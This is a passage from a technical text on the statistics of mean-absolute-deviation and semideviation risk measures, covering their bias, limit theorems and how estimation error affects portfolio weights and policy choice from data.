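In the three-outcome example, the payoff equals its mean of 60 with probability 0.3, and the average of |Y| is 0.798 × 52.9 = 42.2. The sample MAD is therefore too high on average by about 0.3 × 42.2/√n = 12.7/√n. With 1,000 observations, this is about 0.4, or 1% of the true MAD of 40.

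The sample MAD has a much larger bias for the gamble that pays +1,000 or −1,000, each with probability 0.01, because that gamble lands on its mean 98% of the time. With 1,000 observations, its sample MAD averages about 23.5 instead of 20. The ±20 coin flip also has a true MAD of 20, and its sample MAD averages 19.98. An analyst working from data would therefore tend to rate the first gamble as riskier. Most people would agree with that ranking, but the difference in sample MAD is a sampling error that disappears as the data accumulate.

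Few payoffs have a possible outcome exactly equal to their mean, but an outcome near the mean has the same effect in practice. If the rare gamble's prize were 1,001 instead of 1,000, its mean would be 0.01 and the normal limit would formally apply. That limit would not be a useful guide until the sample was large enough to distinguish a mean of 0.01 from zero. Reducing the standard error of the sample mean to 0.01 would take about 200 million observations.

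### The estimated score

To estimate the penalised mean with a semideviation penalty, the decision maker subtracts λ times the sample semideviation from the sample mean. Let p be the probability that the payoff falls below its mean, and suppose that it never lands exactly on it. Combining the error in the sample mean with half of Segers's expansion shows how much each observation contributes to the error in the score. Apart from a constant, the contribution is

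- (1 − λp)(Xᵢ − μ) if the observation is above the mean
- (1 + λ(1 − p))(Xᵢ − μ) if it is below.

These multipliers are the same ones that turned the score into an ordinary mean under altered probabilities. A cautious criterion gives more weight to bad outcomes, so sampling error in those outcomes affects it more. The limiting variance of the estimated score is the variance of the contribution from one observation.

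For normal data p = 1/2, and the errors in the sample mean and the sample semideviation are uncorrelated, so their variances add. The variance from the mean is σ². The sample semideviation is half the sample MAD, so its variance is a quarter as large, 0.363σ²/4 = 0.091σ². With λ = 1, the highest safe weight, the total is

σ² + 0.091σ² = 1.091σ².

The mean accounts for 1/1.091, or about 92%, of this. At λ = 0.5, its share is 98%.

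Suppose an investment has normal monthly returns with a standard deviation of 5%, and the investor has 60 months of data. The semideviation is 1.99%, and its estimate has a standard error of 0.19 percentage points. The estimated mean has a standard error of 0.65 points, which could easily exceed the mean. With λ = 1, the estimated score has a standard error of 0.67 points, which would fall only to 0.65 if the investor knew the semideviation exactly.

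The choice between absolute and squared measures therefore has little effect on the precision of the score when returns are normal. The equivalent weight on the standard deviation, 0.40, gives a total variance of 1.080σ², and Fisher's 12% difference in efficiency shrinks to 1%. When tails are heavier, replacing the semideviation with an equally large standard deviation penalty raises the variance of the estimated score, by 3% for Laplace data and 14% for Student t data with five degrees of freedom.

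The mean's 92% share applies to normal data. If the payoff is skewed, the errors in the mean and the semideviation are correlated, and the direction of the long tail affects the sampling error much more than the choice of measure does. Each payoff in this table has a variance of 1, and the penalty weight on the semideviation is 1.

| Payoff | Variance from the sample mean | Variance of the estimated score |
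|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 | 1.09 |
| Laplace | 1 | 1.13 |
| Exponential, long tail of gains | 1 | 0.46 |
| Exponential, long tail of losses | 1 | 1.93 |

When a payoff has a long tail of gains, a sample with too many large gains makes both the mean and the semideviation too high. Subtracting the semideviation from the mean cancels part of the error, so the penalised mean can be estimated more precisely than the mean alone. When a payoff has a long tail of losses, a sample with too few large losses makes the mean too high and the semideviation too low, and both errors raise the penalised mean. Estimates are therefore least reliable for gambles with a long tail of losses, which a cautious person most needs to assess.

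If the losses have a tail index between 1 and 2, the errors are also asymmetric. At an index of 1.5, the estimate of the gamble's value is too high in two out of three large samples. This affects the sample mean as much as the penalised mean, so no weight between 0 and 1 avoids it.

### Limits for higher-order semideviations

Here s is the semideviation of order r, and order 2 is the standard semideviation. To estimate the mean minus λs, the decision maker replaces the expected values with sample averages. An error in the sample mean changes every shortfall, and the errors carry through to the estimate of s, which is the rth root of the average of the shortfalls' rth powers.

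Dentcheva, Penev and Ruszczyński (2015), in *Statistical Estimation of Composite Risk Functionals and Risk Optimization Problems*, prove a central limit theorem for layered estimates of this kind. It applies the delta method, which replaces each layer with a straight-line approximation near the true value. For payoffs with a finite range and r above 1, √n times the error in the score approaches a normal distribution with mean zero. Converted from losses to gains, with D = max(μ − X, 0) for the shortfall, its variance is that of

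(X − μ) − (λ/r) s^(1−r) × (D^r − s^r + r E[D^(r−1)](X − μ)).

The first term, X − μ, is the error in the reward. In the large bracket, D^r − s^r comes from averaging a limited number of shortfalls, and the remaining term comes from measuring those shortfalls from an estimated mean. The formula for order 1 is simpler and follows from the multipliers above.

For normal data and order 2, the formula gives the standard semideviation a relative standard error of 0.783/√n, compared with 0.756/√n for the semideviation and 0.707/√n for the standard deviation. The standard semideviation uses squared deviations, but only those of observations below the mean. Even so, giving it a weight of 0.56, which matches a weight of 1 on the semideviation, results in a score variance of 1.098σ², less than 1% above the 1.091σ² obtained with the semideviation.

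The theorem also extends to payoffs without a finite range if the shortfalls have a finite moment of order 2r and the gains have a finite variance. When r = 2, a heavy tail with an index of 3 therefore rules out the normal limit if it is in the losses, but not if it is in the gains. The standard deviation loses its normal limit in both cases.

Even when an estimate has a normal limit, that limit can approximate its distribution poorly in finite samples. Dentcheva and colleagues simulated estimates of a related order-2 risk measure. With normal data, the estimates closely followed the predicted normal distribution. With Student t data, the fit was still relatively poor at 4,000 observations for six or eight degrees of freedom, and it failed for four, where the fourth moment is infinite. Higher orders gave larger standard errors and needed larger samples. The problem should be milder for semideviations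 of the same order, because they give extreme losses far less weight than this measure does.

Later work also covers estimates made from smoothed data. A kernel estimator replaces each observation with a narrow distribution around it, then averages over these distributions. Chen, Dentcheva and colleagues (2025), in *Central limit theorems for vector-valued composite functionals with smoothing and applications*, prove limit theorems for estimates that smooth some layers of the calculation and use the raw data in others. For example, an analyst could take the ordinary sample mean and smooth only the shortfalls.

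The smoothed estimate has the same limiting distribution as the plain one, so smoothing doesn't make it more precise in large samples, but it can reduce bias. A shortfall can't be negative, so spreading an observation evenly around its value never lowers its average shortfall, and raises it when the spread values fall on both sides of the mean. This offsets the sample semideviation's tendency to be too low. For normal data, spreading each observation with a standard deviation of σ/√n removes the bias exactly, although the analyst would have to estimate σ.

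The clouds must also shrink quickly enough as data accumulate. Chen and colleagues require the bias from smoothing to vanish faster than 1/√n. For the average shortfall of a payoff with a smooth density, that bias is proportional to the cloud's width squared, so the width must shrink faster than n^(−1/4). A width of σ/√n meets this condition. The width usually chosen to smooth a histogram shrinks only as fast as n^(−1/5), so using it here would add a bias that eventually exceeds the sampling error.

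## Estimation error when the estimates are used to choose

A person who picks the option with the best estimated score tends to pick one whose estimate is too favourable. Suppose ten funds have independent, normal monthly returns with the same mean and a standard deviation of 5%, and an investor has 60 months of data on each. Each sample mean has a standard error of 0.65 percentage points. The highest of ten independent normal errors averages 1.54 standard errors, so the fund with the highest sample mean appears, on average, to earn about 1 percentage point a month more than its true mean. This bias comes entirely from choosing the highest estimate, because each sample mean is unbiased on its own.

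*Sample vs. Population Mean-Variance Efficient Portfolios* finds that even comparing portfolios in pairs requires 50–100 observations to keep the ranking error to 5%, and such comparisons rarely had that many. An investor who chooses weights is comparing infinitely many portfolios, and Broadie, in *Computing Efficient Frontiers using Estimated Parameters*, found that the errors grow with the number of securities. A longer history reduces these errors only if the means and risks stayed the same throughout.

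Sample estimates also understate the risk of the chosen portfolio. In *Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection*, Hu (2026) simulated 50 assets with normal returns and minimised the sample variance for a required mean. The true minimum was 0.0328. In five runs with 100 observations each, the sample minimum was between 0.0105 and 0.0150, less than half the true value. With 1,000 observations it was between 0.0279 and 0.0325, still too low every time.

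Simaan's 1997 paper *Estimation Risk in Portfolio Selection* criticised Konno and Yamazaki's MAD model for skipping the covariance matrix, and found that it carries more estimation risk than the variance model. Both models did worse with few observations per asset and for investors with a high tolerance for risk. The advantage of variance was also largest with few observations, but for investors with a low tolerance for risk.

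If returns are normal, the sample means and covariances contain all the information in the data about their distribution. The sample MAD also depends on details that are noise in this case, such as which months happened to land just above the portfolio's mean.

### Assets per observation

In *Noise sensitivity of portfolio selection under various risk measures*, Kondor, Pafka and Nagy (2005) isolated errors in estimating risk from errors in estimating means. They simulated T periods of independent normal returns on N identical assets and looked for the least risky portfolio, with no required mean and no limit on short selling. The best portfolio puts 1/N of the money in each asset. Their error ratio, q₀, is the true risk of the portfolio chosen from the sample divided by the true risk of this equal-weighted portfolio.

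For variance, with risk measured by the standard deviation, the average ratio in large samples is

q₀ = 1/√(1 − N/T).

Only the number of assets per observation matters. Five assets with 25 observations and 100 assets with 500 have about the same proportional error.

The chosen portfolio's true standard deviation is q₀ times the true minimum, and its standard deviation in the sample is below that minimum by the same factor, because fitting each weight uses up roughly one observation. With one asset for every two observations, the sample standard deviation is 29% below the true minimum and the portfolio's true standard deviation is 41% above it. The typical error in a weight, relative to the true weight of 1/N, is √(q₀² − 1).

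| Assets per observation | Apparent risk ÷ lowest possible | Actual risk ÷ lowest possible | Typical error in a weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 23% |
| 0.2 | 0.89 | 1.12 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 100% |
| 0.9 | 0.32 | 3.16 | 300% |

Estimation error affects the portfolio's weights much more than its risk. With 100 assets and 500 observations, a typical weight is off by half its true value, but the risk is only 12% above the minimum. An investor who re-estimates the weights every day may not notice the errors, because successive samples share almost all their data and so the weights change slowly.

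Kondor and colleagues found a higher error ratio for the MAD than for variance. Both ratios grow without limit as the number of assets approaches the number of observations, and near that point they behave the same way. With enough assets, an investor can find a portfolio that had no deviation in any past period. Variance and the MAD are then both zero in the sample, so the two methods choose the same portfolio.

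Tail measures did worse. The most extreme one, maximal loss, counts only the worst period in the sample. Minimising it fails completely if one asset happened to beat another in every period. Buying the first and selling the second short then never lost money in the sample, so a larger position always looks safer and no best portfolio exists. For two assets and two periods, the chance that a solution exists is 1/2. For N assets and T periods it is

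2^(1−T) × Σₖ C(T − 1, k), with k running from N − 1 to T − 1,

where C(T − 1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from T − 1. With ten assets, the chance is 68% for 20 periods and 99% for 30. In large samples, a solution almost always exists with fewer than one asset for every two observations and almost never with more.

Lower-tail averages have the same problem. Kondor and colleagues were surprised to find that a solution becomes less likely as the average includes more of the outcomes. As the fraction included approaches one, the measure approaches the mean, and an investor who can sell short without limit can make the sample mean as high as she likes.

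A penalised mean can fail in this way too. If some combination of purchases and equal short sales has a sample mean greater than λ times its sample semideviation, adding more of it always raises the score. With N identical assets, normal returns and T observations, the best such combination has a squared ratio of sample mean to sample standard deviation of about (N/T)/(1 − N/T). At λ = 1 the score has no upper limit once this exceeds 1/(2π), which happens when there is more than about one asset for every seven observations. Minimising the MAD alone cannot fail like this because the MAD is never negative.

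### Corners, medians and averages

Kondor and colleagues explain the MAD's extra error geometrically. Before the weights are required to add up to 1, all the weightings with the same sample risk form a surface. This surface is a smooth ellipsoid for variance and a polyhedron, with flat faces and corners, for the MAD. As the risk level rises from zero, the surface expands, and the best portfolio is the point where it first touches the plane of weights that add up to 1. A polyhedron usually touches the plane at a corner, and in a new sample the solution can jump to a different corner.

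In the earlier two-asset example, the corners are the shares of asset A that would have made the portfolio's return equal to its mean in each of the three periods. These shares are 1/3, 1/2 and 1/4, respectively. The deviation in period t changes by aₜ per unit of A, and the values of aₜ are 12, −4 and −8.

The share with the lowest variance is a weighted average of the three, with weights aₜ²:

(144 × 1/3 + 16 × 1/2 + 64 × 1/4) ÷ 224 = 9/28.

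The share with the lowest MAD is 1/3, which is their median when weighted by |aₜ|. A small change in the data can move the halfway point of the total weight from one value to the next, and the median then jumps to that value, whereas an average moves only slightly.

The corners explain why MAD solutions jump, but they don't show whether those solutions have larger errors. The corners exist whatever the distribution of returns, and for some distributions a median is more precise than an average.

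### Choosing weights as a regression

Regression theory gives the size of the errors. Let Y be the return on the last asset and Zⱼ = Y − rⱼ the amount by which it beats asset j. Because the weights add up to 1, the portfolio's return is

Y − x₁Z₁ − … − xₙ₋₁Zₙ₋₁.

Choosing the weights is therefore the same as predicting Y from the differences Zⱼ, and the portfolio's deviations are the prediction errors. Minimising the sample variance is ordinary least squares. Minimising the sample MAD is least-absolute-deviations regression, except that the errors must average zero instead of having a median of zero. For normal returns, this change in the condition makes no difference in large samples.

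With two assets there is a single difference Z, measured here from its mean. Let eₜ be the portfolio's deviation in period t. At the solutions,

- least squares makes Σ eₜZₜ equal to zero
- least absolute deviations makes Σ sign(eₜ)Zₜ zero, or as close to zero as possible.

The sampling noise in the first sum has variance σ²ΣZₜ², and in the second ΣZₜ². A small change b in the weight shifts the first sum by bΣZₜ². It shifts the second only in periods where eₜ is close enough to zero to change sign, so by about 2f(0)bΣZₜ², where f(0) is the density of the deviations at zero. Dividing the noise by the squared response gives the variance of each estimated weight:

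σ²/ΣZₜ² for least squares, and 1/(4f(0)²ΣZₜ²) for least absolute deviations.

For normal returns f(0) = 1/(σ√(2π)), so the second variance is π/2, or 1.57, times the first. An investor who minimises the MAD therefore needs 57% more data to estimate the weights as well as one who minimises the variance. For estimating one payoff's spread, the efficiency of 0.876 implied only 14% more. The gap is larger for the weights because the condition for the best weights uses only the sign of each deviation, while the sample MAD also uses its size.

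The simulations match this calculation. With 20 observations per asset, the minimum-variance portfolio's true variance is about 5% above the lowest possible, according to the formula for q₀. Multiplying that excess by π/2 gives about 8% for the minimum-MAD portfolio. The standard deviations are therefore about 3% and 4% above the minimum, so minimizing the MAD instead of the variance adds little risk when data are plentiful.

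### When heavy tails reverse the order

*Efficient and Adaptive Estimation of Portfolio Weights with Spectral Risk Measures* (Zhou and Yuan, 2026) extends the comparison to heavy tails. Spectral risk measures average the losses in the worst fraction κ of outcomes, over one or more values of κ. The average of the worst half of outcomes equals the mean minus the average distance from the median. If the mean is fixed, maximising that average therefore minimises the absolute deviation from the median, which equals the MAD when returns are symmetric.

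In their model, a random factor W multiplies the deviations of all assets in the same period, so calm and turbulent periods affect every asset together. Such returns are elliptical, so all these measures share an efficient set with variance and differ only in how precisely an investor can estimate the best portfolio. For the portfolio with the least risk, their formulas give the variance of the minimum-MAD weights relative to the minimum-variance weights as

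(π/2) × E[W²]³ ÷ (E[W]² × E[W⁴]).

| Returns | Variance of the estimated spread of one payoff, MAD ÷ standard deviation | Variance of the estimated weights, MAD ÷ variance |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.14 | 1.57 |
| Student t, 15 degrees of freedom | 0.99 | 1.38 |
| Laplace | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Student t, 5 degrees of freedom | 0.43 | 0.62 |

Returns must have heavier tails for the MAD to outperform the variance in choosing portfolio weights than in measuring the risk of a single payoff. For Student t returns, the MAD gives the smaller estimation error below about 7 degrees of freedom for weights and below about 15 for a single payoff. With four degrees of freedom or fewer, the fourth moment is infinite and the estimated minimum-variance weights no longer have their usual normal limit, but the minimum-MAD weights still do as long as the variance is finite.

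The tie between the two methods under Laplace returns depends on the assets being volatile at the same times. If the portfolio's deviations were Laplace but independent of the differences between assets, the earlier formula would give a ratio of 1/2, because the Laplace density is high at zero. So the shape of the portfolio's return distribution doesn't by itself determine which method is better.

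For normal returns, averages over a small tail are much less precise than the MAD. The factor of 1.57 for the worst half of outcomes rises to 4.5 for the worst 5% and 14 for the worst 1%. Zhou and Yuan prove that no single tail fraction in the range they allow is the most efficient, and that a suitable mixture of tail averages can come as close as desired to the precision of variance, or exceed it. They also show how to learn the mixture from the same data without losing precision in large samples.

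If returns are close to normal, an investor who wants a low mean absolute deviation (MAD) will usually get a lower true MAD by minimising the sample variance than by minimising the sample MAD. This is less reliable when returns are skewed, because the portfolio with the lowest true variance may then differ from the one with the lowest true MAD.

### Investors who also want a high mean

The factor of 1.57 applies to an investor who only wants the least risk. With a target for the mean, errors in the estimated means also affect the weights, and they do so equally under both measures. Let c be the extra standard deviation that one more unit of mean costs along the efficient set. For normal returns, Zhou and Yuan's results make the ratio of the two variances

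(π/2 + c²)/(1 + c²)

for the part of the error that depends on the choice of measure. The rest is the same for both.

An investor who puts a weight of λ on the standard deviation chooses a portfolio where c = 1/λ, since she accepts more risk until an extra unit of mean adds 1/λ to the standard deviation. A weight of 1 on the semideviation corresponds to 0.40 on the standard deviation, which gives c² = 6.28 and a ratio of 1.08. Halving the weight gives a ratio of 1.02. For normal returns, using the MAD therefore adds at most about 8% to the variance of the portfolio weights within the safe range for the semideviation. This fits Simaan's finding that the advantage of variance is largest for investors with a low tolerance for risk.

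In 1993, Vijay Chopra and William Ziemba calculated how much estimation errors reduced an investor's certainty equivalent, assuming normal returns, no short selling and constant absolute risk aversion. Errors in the means caused roughly ten times as much loss as errors of the same relative size in the variances, and the ratio was higher for investors with more tolerance for risk. For most investors who use estimated means, improving those estimates or relying on them less should therefore matter more than choosing between variance and the MAD.

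### Constraints, shrinkage and robust models

A ban on short selling keeps the error ratio from growing without limit, because no weight can go below 0 or above 1. Kondor and colleagues argue that the ban hides the instability without removing it. Many weights end up at exactly zero, and which ones are zero varies from sample to sample. This is a serious objection for someone who wants to know the best weights, but it matters less to someone who only wants low risk, since quite different portfolios can have nearly the same risk.

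Shrinkage moves the estimates towards a simple default. In the simulated market of identical assets, moving every weight halfway to 1/N halves its error and cuts the excess variance to a quarter. With one asset for every two observations, the excess falls from 100% to 25%. This example overstates the benefit because equal weights are exactly right there, whereas in a real market shrinkage adds some bias while reducing noise. Still, Hu cites a 2009 comparison in which portfolios based on sample means and variances did not consistently beat equal weights.

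Variance has a practical advantage because analysts can reduce estimation error by shrinking the covariance matrix or fitting it with a few common factors. Kondor and colleagues noted in 2005 that hardly any such methods existed for other measures. But an investor can also limit the weights, whatever the risk measure. Capping the sum of the absolute weights keeps the MAD problem linear. For variance, Hu shows that the error in the estimated minimum still shrinks in proportion to 1/√n under such limits, so they can reduce the error without reducing the need for data.

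Robust optimisation applies the earlier worst-case reasoning to the estimates and assumes that the true values lie in a set around them. Suppose one asset has an estimated mean of 1% with a standard error of 0.65 points, and another has 0.8% with a standard error of 0.2 points. If the set extends one standard error in each direction, their worst-case means are 0.35% and 0.6%, so the second asset now looks better.

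Ghahtarani, Saif and Ghasemi (2021), in *Robust Portfolio Selection Problems*, explain that assuming the worst for every asset at once is usually too cautious. An ellipsoidal uncertainty set is less cautious but makes the problem non-linear. A third kind of set limits the total error, so the investor can choose how cautious to be and keep a linear program.

*A robust mean absolute deviation model for portfolio optimization* (Moon and Yao, 2011) presents a robust version of the MAD model that remains a linear program. It generally outperformed the ordinary MAD model on market data, though Moon and Yao advise against using it in some circumstances. This result supports protecting a MAD portfolio against estimation error, but it is not evidence that MAD is a better starting point than variance.

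### A guarantee for policies chosen from data

These results mostly concern portfolios, but a planner who chooses a policy from data has the same problem. Burgh and Melo score each policy by the mean of people's welfare minus λ times its semideviation, with λ up to 1. They bound the planner's regret, which is the true score of the best available policy minus that of the policy that scores best in the sample. They treat each policy's effect on each kind of person as known, so the only error comes from observing a sample of n people instead of the whole population.

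Let K be the width of the range of possible welfare, and let R measure how well the available policies can fit random noise. A larger set of policies has a larger R, because it offers more chances for a flattering error. Define

Q = 4R + 2K/√n + K√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

With probability at least 1 − δ, regret is at most 2Q for a planner who cares only about the mean. With a semideviation penalty, once the sample is large enough, the bound is

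(4/α)Q + (8K/α)√(2π/n),

where α is the smallest probability, over all the policies, that welfare falls below its mean. For standard sets of policies, such as simple cut-offs, both bounds shrink at roughly the rate 1/√n.

The proof requires that no policy puts positive probability on exactly its mean or concentrates outcomes too tightly around it. Otherwise, a small error in the sample mean could greatly change the share of people who appear to be below it. The three-outcome example breaks this condition because its outcome equals its mean with probability 0.3.

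The bound is also very loose. With 10,000 people, K = 1, α = 1/2, δ = 0.05 and R small enough to ignore, it is 0.06 for the mean alone but 0.66 with the semideviation penalty, about two-thirds of the whole range of welfare.

Much of this looseness comes from the proof method. Burgh and Melo use the earlier formula that mixes the mean with a lower-tail average, and their bound on the error in that average grows like 1/κ as the fraction κ shrinks. But the mixture gives that average a weight of only λκ, which cancels the 1/κ.

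A more direct argument uses neither α nor the condition near the mean. Replacing the true mean with the sample mean changes each shortfall by at most the error in the mean. The error in the semideviation is therefore at most that error plus the error from averaging shortfalls below a fixed point. With a slight adjustment to δ, Q bounds both errors for all the policies at once. The error in any policy's score is then at most (1 + 2λ)Q, and regret is at most twice that. At λ = 1, the regret bound is 6Q, or about 0.2 in the example.
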